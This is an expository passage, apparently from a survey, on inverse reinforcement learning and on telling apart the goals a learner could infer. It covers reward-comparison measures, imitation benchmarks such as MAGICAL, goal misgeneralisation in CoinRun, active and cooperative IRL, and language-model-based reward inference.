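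*STARC* (2023) proves that no measure like EPIC is *sound*. A small distance under such a measure doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst returns an agent can achieve. Two rewards can give opposite values to everything an agent can bring about, yet share enormous values for outcomes that never occur. Their correlation is then close to 1 and their distance close to 0, even though the best policy under one is the worst under the other. EPIC does come with an upper limit on the loss, but the limit grows with the size of the rewards, so it is useless here.

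STARC distances, which Skalse and Abate use in their worst-case theorems, avoid this by also removing redistribution. Doing so requires the environment's dynamics, so each distance applies to only one environment, and someone worried about transfer has to compute it with the new dynamics.

Both measures also need the true reward. Michaud and colleagues note that EPIC is therefore useful for testing algorithms but not for checking a reward learned from a real person, whose true reward nobody can write down. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates the learned reward on transitions unlike those it was trained on, where its values may be inaccurate.

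### The MAGICAL benchmark

Fu and colleagues' tests changed one maze and one robot. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built a broader set to measure how well imitation methods generalise a demonstrator's intent. A simulated robot with a gripper moves around a flat workspace containing coloured blocks and coloured regions. It has eight tasks:

- push a block to the opposite corner
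- drive into a region and stay there
- push all the blocks of a region's colour into that region
- arrange the blocks in a line
- find a duplicate of a given block
- remove the one block that doesn't match its region
- group the blocks by colour
- group the blocks by shape

All the demonstrations for a task start from the same arrangement. Some tests change the positions, slightly or completely, and others change the colours, the shapes or the physics. Two further tests change several things at once. Toyer and colleagues chose starting arrangements that rule out obvious misreadings, so that a person who watched a few demonstrations could work out the goal.

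They trained each method five times per task, with ten demonstrations each time, and scored the resulting policies from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores across tasks for behavioural cloning and GAIL, an adversarial imitation method.

| Method | As demonstrated | Small shifts | Random layout | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
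| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Both methods lost most of their score when the layout changed. (The corner task has no random-layout version, so that column covers seven tasks.) The policies' behaviour suggests that they lacked skill rather than misread the goal. On some tasks the robot made the same movement wherever the blocks were, so it wasn't competently pursuing a different goal. In the task of removing the mismatched block, for example, it always drove forward in a similar arc. Faced with a new colour, robots sometimes froze or set off in the wrong direction.

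The effect of the camera also points to a lack of skill. Most policies saw the workspace from the robot's own position. When Toyer and colleagues switched to a fixed view of the whole workspace, the cloned policies' average for random layouts fell from 0.14 to 0.04, although the demonstrations showed the same goals. In the task of driving into a region, policies with the robot's view had learned to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works in any layout. With the fixed view, robots often spun on the spot or got stuck in a corner.

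The experiments also didn't include the retraining test. Toyer and colleagues scored the trained policies and didn't train new ones on a learned reward. They tried a form of Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, but it produced adequate policies only for the corner task. The MAGICAL scores are therefore good evidence that these methods generalised badly in 2020, but weak evidence that they misread the demonstrator's goal.

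Later results have the same limitation. Chen, Toyer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation*, returned to three of the tasks with five demonstrations each. They first trained the networks to extract useful information from images, then trained them to imitate. Pretraining largely solved the problem with colours in the task of driving into a region, raising scores for new colours from 0.54 to between 0.97 and 1.00. It didn't help with layouts. In the task of matching blocks to a region, the score for ordinary cloning fell from 0.76 to 0.05 when the layout changed, and the pretrained versions scored 0.04 or 0.05.

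The newer Labyrinth benchmark isolates skill more cleanly. In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) trained six methods on small mazes and tested them on mazes with different walls. In the main experiment, the start was always at the lower left and the goal at the upper right. A learner that mistook the goal for "the upper right corner" could still have solved every maze, so this misreading can't explain a failure. Behavioural cloning solved 37 per cent of the training mazes and 2 per cent of the test mazes, and no method solved more than 5 per cent of the test mazes. With a larger network and the same demonstrations, cloning solved 53 per cent of the test mazes, so the smaller network's failures were largely due to a lack of skill.

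### The agent that ran past the coin

A failure caused by a wrong goal looks quite different in *CoinRun*, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

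The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behaviour.

An agent that runs to the right could have learned to move right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the *critic*, the network that estimated future rewards during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

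Langosco and colleagues also give a formal way to separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. For a recorded run τ, they compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) P(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) P(d).

The first probability averages over goals R that an agent might be pursuing. The second averages over fixed rules d that a device might use to react to what is in front of it, with no goal involved. Goal misgeneralisation means that the true reward is low but the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. In a test on artificial paths through a grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of coming from an agent with a goal. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. The robot that always drove the same arc in MAGICAL would probably count as a device too. The calculation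 quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and was not applied to CoinRun.

Inferring a trained agent's goal is itself an IRL problem, with the agent as the demonstrator. As in other IRL problems, several goals can explain the same behavior, which is why the experiment included the permeable wall.

The CoinRun agent and the learner in the corridor with the cup fail for the same reason. Two goals fit everything seen in training, and the learner ends up with the position instead of the object. However, the corridor learner has to infer the reward, whereas the CoinRun agent received the correct reward throughout. The CoinRun agent also does not infer a goal as a separate step. "Move right" is the researchers' description of its behaviour, and the agent has no learned reward function that they could freeze, inspect or correct.

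The remedy also differs. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. The game's reward was already correct in those levels, so nobody had to specify what the agent should do. An IRL learner would need new evidence from the demonstrator.

The two failures can also occur together. A learner may infer the right reward and train a policy on it in the old environment, but the policy may then pursue a different goal in the new one. Someone who tested only that policy would wrongly blame the inferred reward. The retraining test avoids this mistake because it trains a fresh policy in the new environment, where the reward can correct the policy's behaviour.

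### What counts as the right generalisation

One objection to the word "misgeneralisation" is that it presumes one correct way to extend what an agent learned. The original CoinRun levels don't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end, so an agent that runs right has extended its training as faithfully as one that seeks the coin. The word also suggests that the agent had the right goal and misapplied it, but the agent may never have had a goal involving coins, since the critic's estimates hardly changed when the researchers removed the coin from the image.

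One reply is that the word describes a departure from what the designers intended, just as a programmer can call a program's output wrong because it isn't what she meant. Langosco and colleagues define failure this way, by the intended reward. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

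In IRL the standard is less arbitrary, because the demonstrator had a goal before the learner started watching. A driver who parks in the shade all summer has some goal, and a learner can misread it. But the driver may never have thought about where to park in winter, in which case there may not yet be a correct answer for the learner to infer.

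## Gathering evidence that separates the candidate goals

The learner in the corridor assigned a probability of 0.3 to the cup and 0.7 to the right-hand end, and observing more walks to a cup in cell 5 could not change those figures. Suppose somebody moves the cup to cell 1 and the learner sees the person step left once from cell 3. That step has a probability of 0.88 if the person wants the cup and 0.12 if the person wants the right-hand end, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the cup by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.17, and the probability that the person wants the cup rises from 0.30 to 0.76. A second left step from cell 3 on another day would raise it to 0.96.

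A single step can also mislead the learner. In 12 of 100 cases, a person who wants the cup steps right by mistake. A learner that saw this would lower the probability that the person wants the cup to 0.05, and would need to see a few more walks to correct this estimate.

A new situation provides useful evidence only if the candidate goals would lead the person to act differently in it. If the person starts in cell 2 while the cup is still in cell 5, or somebody repaints the walls, the person would take the same steps under either goal, so the odds don't change. The left step also fails to separate some goals. If the saucer under the cup moved with it, someone who wants the saucer is just as likely to step left as someone who wants the cup.

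### Learning from a series of tasks

In the repeated IRL of Amin and colleagues, each task adds a known reward to a driver's private reward, which stays the same across tasks. A learner that is allowed to choose the tasks can measure the private reward by varying the known one.

Suppose boxing in a neighbour is worth −0.3 to the driver, and the learner starts with a range of −1 to 1 for that value. The driver can stay where she is or leave for a place worth 0. With no bonus for staying she leaves, so the value is at most 0. With a bonus of 0.5 she stays, so it is at least −0.5. With a bonus of 0.25 she leaves again, so it is between −0.5 and −0.25. Each task halves the interval, and after seven tasks the learner can estimate the value to within 0.01. The same seven tasks can be used to estimate the values of all states at once, because the learner can set a separate bonus in each state. The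 number of demonstrations grows as log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

This assumes that a demonstration shows what the driver does from every state, not just on one trip, and that she never makes a mistake. The bigger assumption is that the learner can set up any task it likes.

Amin and colleagues also study the case where the learner has no say in the tasks. It proposes a policy for each one, and the person demonstrates a better policy only if the proposal would lose more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains the true reward and plans with the reward at its centre. Each correction shows on which side of a plane through the centre the true reward lies. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown reward values, it makes at most

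2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, whatever tasks come up. For ten unknown values and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes. Some other algorithm might do better, but Amin and colleagues prove that none can avoid a number of mistakes that grows with d log(1/ε) in the worst case.

This bound limits mistakes, but a learner can misunderstand the goal without making any. If the cup never leaves cell 5, a learner that believes the goal is the right-hand end makes no mistakes and learns nothing about the cup. The bound also relies on a person noticing when a plan is bad. If she corrects the learner with a single trip, she has to start from the state where the learner went wrong, since a trip from the usual starting point might never reach that state.

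### When two environments are enough

Changing how the environment works can also separate candidate goals, as changing the bonuses can. The two trolley operators behaved identically on the original trolley, although the first wanted the trolley in the goods shed and the second wanted to avoid a shock from the left button. Let b be how much more an operator values pressing the right button than the left one, apart from where the trolley goes. Let w be how much more she values the shed than the siding, discounted by one step. She then values pressing the right button over the left by b + w on the original trolley, and by b − w after an electrician swaps the buttons' destinations.

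| Operator | b + w, before the swap | b − w, after the swap | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the trolley in the shed | 9 | −9 | b = 0, w = 9 |
| Wants to avoid the shock | 9 | 9 | b = 9, w = 0 |

The learner can work out b and w separately only by observing the operator under both wirings. It has to infer the sizes of these gaps from how often the operator slips, which is about once in 8,100 presses at a gap of 9. Telling these two operators apart is much easier, because they press different buttons after the swap.

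Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general test, building on Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy demonstrator. Two demonstrators with the same reward in different environments must satisfy

α log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = α log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

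for every state and action, since both sides equal the reward. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations and 2n unknown state values. The reward is determined up to an added constant exactly when 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. This depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so a researcher who knows them can check whether two environments will be enough before recording anybody.

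In an experiment by Rolland and colleagues on a grid of 100 cells, a fifth of the moves were random in one environment and two fifths in the other. This pair of environments passed the test, and the researchers recovered the reward up to a constant. If the two environments are nearly the same, though, small errors in the estimated dynamics can hide the difference between them. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also provide enough evidence if they discount the future differently.

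Observing people in any number of environments cannot separate goals that differ only in how they value something nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. Someone who enjoys sunshine and someone who is indifferent to it will behave alike if they can't change how much sun they see. A learner that confuses them will do no harm until it makes a choice that affects how much sun they see, such as where to book their holidays.

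Predicting behaviour in one new environment takes less evidence than identifying the reward. The existing data are enough if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward further. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where wind pushes the agent around. Data from four demonstrators under different patterns of wind left the reward ambiguous, but the rewards that fitted the data led to the right policy under new patterns too.

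In a model of a firm's investment decisions, two environments provided only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward. The reward became fully identifiable once the learner knew that it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. If that list left out something the manager cared about, such as the firm's reputation, the learner would infer a precise but incomplete reward function.

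### Choosing the next demonstration

When each demonstration costs a skilled person's time, it matters which environment comes next. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is for a learner with a fixed list of environments, such as a driving simulator's road conditions, and an expert willing to demonstrate in any of them. It aims to make the transfer loss small even in the worst environment on the list:

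max over P of [ V_P(π_P(R)) − V_P(π_P(R̂)) ].

Here P is an environment, R is the true reward and R̂ is the inferred one. π_P(R) is the best policy for R in P, and V_P is a policy's true value there, including the entropy bonus. The method has four steps:

1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn until the estimate of the reward is reliable.
2. Fit the reward's weights to all the demonstrations so far, so that the best policies produce about the same feature counts as the expert did. Leave out the parts of the reward that an environment can't reveal.
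3. For each environment, calculate how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the weights changed, and compare this with the information already collected.
4. Ask for a demonstration in the environment with the largest information gain, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the learner has ten demonstrations from the original trolley and one from the rewired trolley, all equally informative. It has ten units of information about b + w and one about b − w. Another demonstration on the original trolley would increase its information about b + w by a tenth, while another on the rewired trolley would double its information about b − w. The learner therefore requests a demonstration on the rewired trolley. With more than two weights, the gain from a demonstration is the largest ratio of new to existing information over all the ways the weights could change.

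After the first phase, the bound on the transfer loss shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the bound. A longer list of environments lengthens the first phase but does not slow this rate. For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, which no demonstration on the list can reduce. This term depends on how far good behaviour in the new environment relies on parts of the reward that the listed environments never reveal. For example, if every corridor on the list has the cup in cell 5, the method can only choose among corridors where demonstrations can't show whether the goal is the cup or the cell.

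The experiments used random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method had ten training environments and 100 demonstrations. The table gives each method's worst loss, multiplied by 100, across 1,000 unseen environments. In the first column, the training environments were all about equally different from one another. In the second, some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

| Method | Evenly varied environments | Unevenly varied environments |
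|---|---|---|
| Active choice, without the first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with the first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method of designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking all environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments were evenly varied, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one. Choosing which environments to use helped mainly when some were redundant. Although inferred rewards are supposed to transfer to new environments, a reward inferred from a single environment transferred worse than copying the expert's actions.

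Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most on a set of 100 mazes. Without the first phase, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. The theoretical guarantee covers only the version with the first phase, which caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The learner often asked for demonstrations in mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable cell had a higher reward than the others.

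The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner can compute the best policy in each environment, and that the expert is nearly optimal with a known degree of randomness. It can't discover a feature missing from its list. It also can't detect a false belief that the expert holds in every environment, because demonstrations shaped by that belief would all support the same wrong reward.

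### Corrections that reveal a missing feature

When a person interrupts a robot during a task, she provides evidence of where the robot's idea of the goal differs from her own. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) uses such corrections to work out what is wrong with the robot's list of features. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and the person pushes the arm aside.

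The robot first checks whether any feature that it already has explains the push. It calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its features by the same amount as the actual push, u, and computes its confidence in the correction as

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

The constant k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much she minds the effort. If the push was an efficient way to change some feature, u* is close to u and the confidence is high, so the robot raises or lowers that feature's weight. If the push changed none of the features, u* is 0 and the confidence is low, because the person's effort seems to have achieved nothing.

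Confidence may be low because the robot lacks a feature for the laptop, or because it learned one that works only where the laptop used to stand. To find out which, the robot shifts copies of the original and corrected paths to the laptop's old position and recalculates its features there. In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the shifted original path and 18.6 on the shifted corrected path, while the vase feature was 0 on both. The robot concluded that the laptop feature explained the push and moved that feature to the laptop's new position. If no feature had explained the push, the robot would have asked the person for data to learn a new one.

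The test covered one simulated arm and two objects, and the method assumes that people correct one feature at a time. Lourenço and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a wrong list of features from a wrong model of the person, so a careless push can look like a missing feature.

The robot can also make the opposite error, when a feature it already has happens to fit a correction that the person made for another reason. Suppose a parking robot has a feature for distance from the office door but none for shade. If the driver steers it from the bay by the door to a shaded bay at the far end, the robot may infer with high confidence that she prefers to park far from the door. Corrections also provide no evidence about mistakes that the person doesn't notice, or about situations the robot hasn't yet reached.

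### Questions and deliberate teaching

A robot can also ask the person what she wants. In the choice between the desk and the meeting room, leaving the coffee on the shelf was worth 7 and delivering it to the right place was worth 10. If the person always answers correctly, the robot should ask whenever interrupting her reduces the value by less than 3. But it can only ask about possibilities it has thought of. A person asked "Desk or meeting room?" may answer "Desk" without mentioning that she wanted tea.

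Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, rewards answers that people rate highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that judging single answers discourages an assistant from hedging or asking for clarification. They prefer to treat assistance as a game in which the assistant's success depends on a goal that only the user knows, so the assistant has a reason to find out what the goal is.

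*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduces the cooperative IRL game, in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human therefore benefits from teaching and the robot from learning. Ordinary IRL assumes that the human acts as if no robot were watching, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always the best way to teach.

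In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
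| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Two staples are worth more in themselves but are less informative about θ, because they suggest that it could be anything below 0.5. The human does better overall by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert demonstration goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest. An instructive demonstration also visits the other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, a robot running ordinary maximum-entropy IRL lost less reward after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones. The simulated human knew exactly how the robot learned, which real people usually don't.

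Teaching also creates a new way to misread people, because a robot that expects instruction may interpret every detour as instruction, even if the person is taking her usual route past the printer. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that when a robot may be wrong about whether a person is teaching, it is safer to assume that she isn't. Their experiments with human data supported the result. The underlying difficulty, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit, is that what the robot learns from an action depends on everything it assumes the human would have done under other goals.

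Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open how a human and a robot come to agree on the meaning of their actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let both learn nearly optimal policies over repeated interactions. People would still have to learn roughly as the algorithm prescribes.

Computation was another obstacle. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. Laidlaw and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with an assistant that helps a player build houses in the video game Minecraft. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, and only the player knows which one is the goal. The assistant predicts the player's next actions and plans its own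 around them.

The assistant reduced a simulated builder's actions on unfamiliar houses from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71 to 80 per cent. It also reduced the number of actions real people took in a study, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It also learned from corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the builder removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks. But every goal in this game is an arrangement of blocks, and the assistant had trained on similar houses. It never had to work out why somebody wanted low walls, or whether they would want them in a different house.

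Even a willing teacher can't always remove the ambiguity. Amin and colleagues note that cooperative IRL considers only one environment, so several rewards may still fit the person's behavior. If the cup is fixed in cell 5, the person cannot show by walking there that the cup is the goal, unless the person and the learner have agreed on a signal beforehand.

### Instructions and language models

The simplest way for a person to signal a goal would be to state it, for example by saying "I want the cup". *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to tell a robot arm which parts of a scene matter. The arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, in a scene described by 19 numbers. A demonstration that curves around the laptop also brings the mug closer to the person, so it could express a preference for avoiding the laptop or for approaching the person.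 The instruction "Stay away" is also ambiguous because it doesn't name what to avoid, but combined with the demonstration it suggests that the robot should stay away from the laptop.

Their system gives a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same points. The model rewrites the instruction to explain the difference between the paths, then marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). Training adds a penalty to the usual maximum-entropy objective:

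λ Σⱼ (1 − m_j) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with its jth number randomly altered. If the model has marked the person's position as irrelevant, a penalty applies whenever the reward function's output changes with that position. The penalty removes an accidental association without requiring a demonstration in which the person stands somewhere else.

With clear instructions, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier language-based method without the penalty. On a real robot arm, its chosen paths lost 45 per cent less reward. The reduction was 59 per cent with perfect markings instead of the language model's, so the model's mistakes noticeably worsened the results.

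In a simple test with three objects and one preference at a time, the language model included the right meaning of an ambiguous instruction among its suggestions only 76.4 per cent of the time. Even after clarification, it missed about 12 per cent of the relevant numbers, and about 30 per cent of those it marked as relevant were not. A stricter version of the method, which deleted everything marked irrelevant, performed poorly because it discarded information the robot needed. Mistakes do less harm with the penalty, because strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh it. Hwang and colleagues also trained the rewards for ambiguous instructions on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so those results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat.

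*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model no description of the task. The model receives recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random, and writes a reward function as a short computer program. The system scores each program by how well it separates the expert's states from the random agent's, then shows the model the states its program got wrong and prompts it to write a better version. A person can read the resulting program, which is an advantage over a neural network. In the corridor example, the program would refer either to the cup or to cell 5, so somebody who knew the goal could spot an error before anyone moved the cup.

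On a set of small grid tasks, such as going to a red ball, GRACE needed 8 expert recordings per task. New agents trained on its rewards usually did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. GAIL did worse on most tasks with 2,000 recordings, but the comparison favours GRACE because GAIL had to work from images, while GRACE's programs received a list of the objects in each cell. On a simulated humanoid robot, GRACE scored between 5,800 and 5,950, while GAIL scored 6,521 using 200 recordings. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model does poorly with the long lists of numbers that describe the robot's body.

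Its most instructive failure was on a task called OpenMatchingDoor. Agents trained on the program's inferred reward succeeded 35 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. Yet the programs had separated expert states from random ones perfectly on all the grid tasks, including in held-out recordings. Since agents could learn from the true reward, the inferred one was either wrong or too hard to learn from.

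Comparing an expert with random behaviour is also a weak way to find out what the expert wants. An agent that wanders about the corridor rarely stays in cell 5, so the goals "be at the cup" and "be in cell 5" distinguish the expert from it equally well. A language model would probably favour the cup, because its training text includes a great deal about people and cups. This gives the learner a better prior, which will often be right, but it is not evidence about this particular person. If she was walking to the end of the corridor for exercise, the prior would make the learner more confident in the wrong goal.
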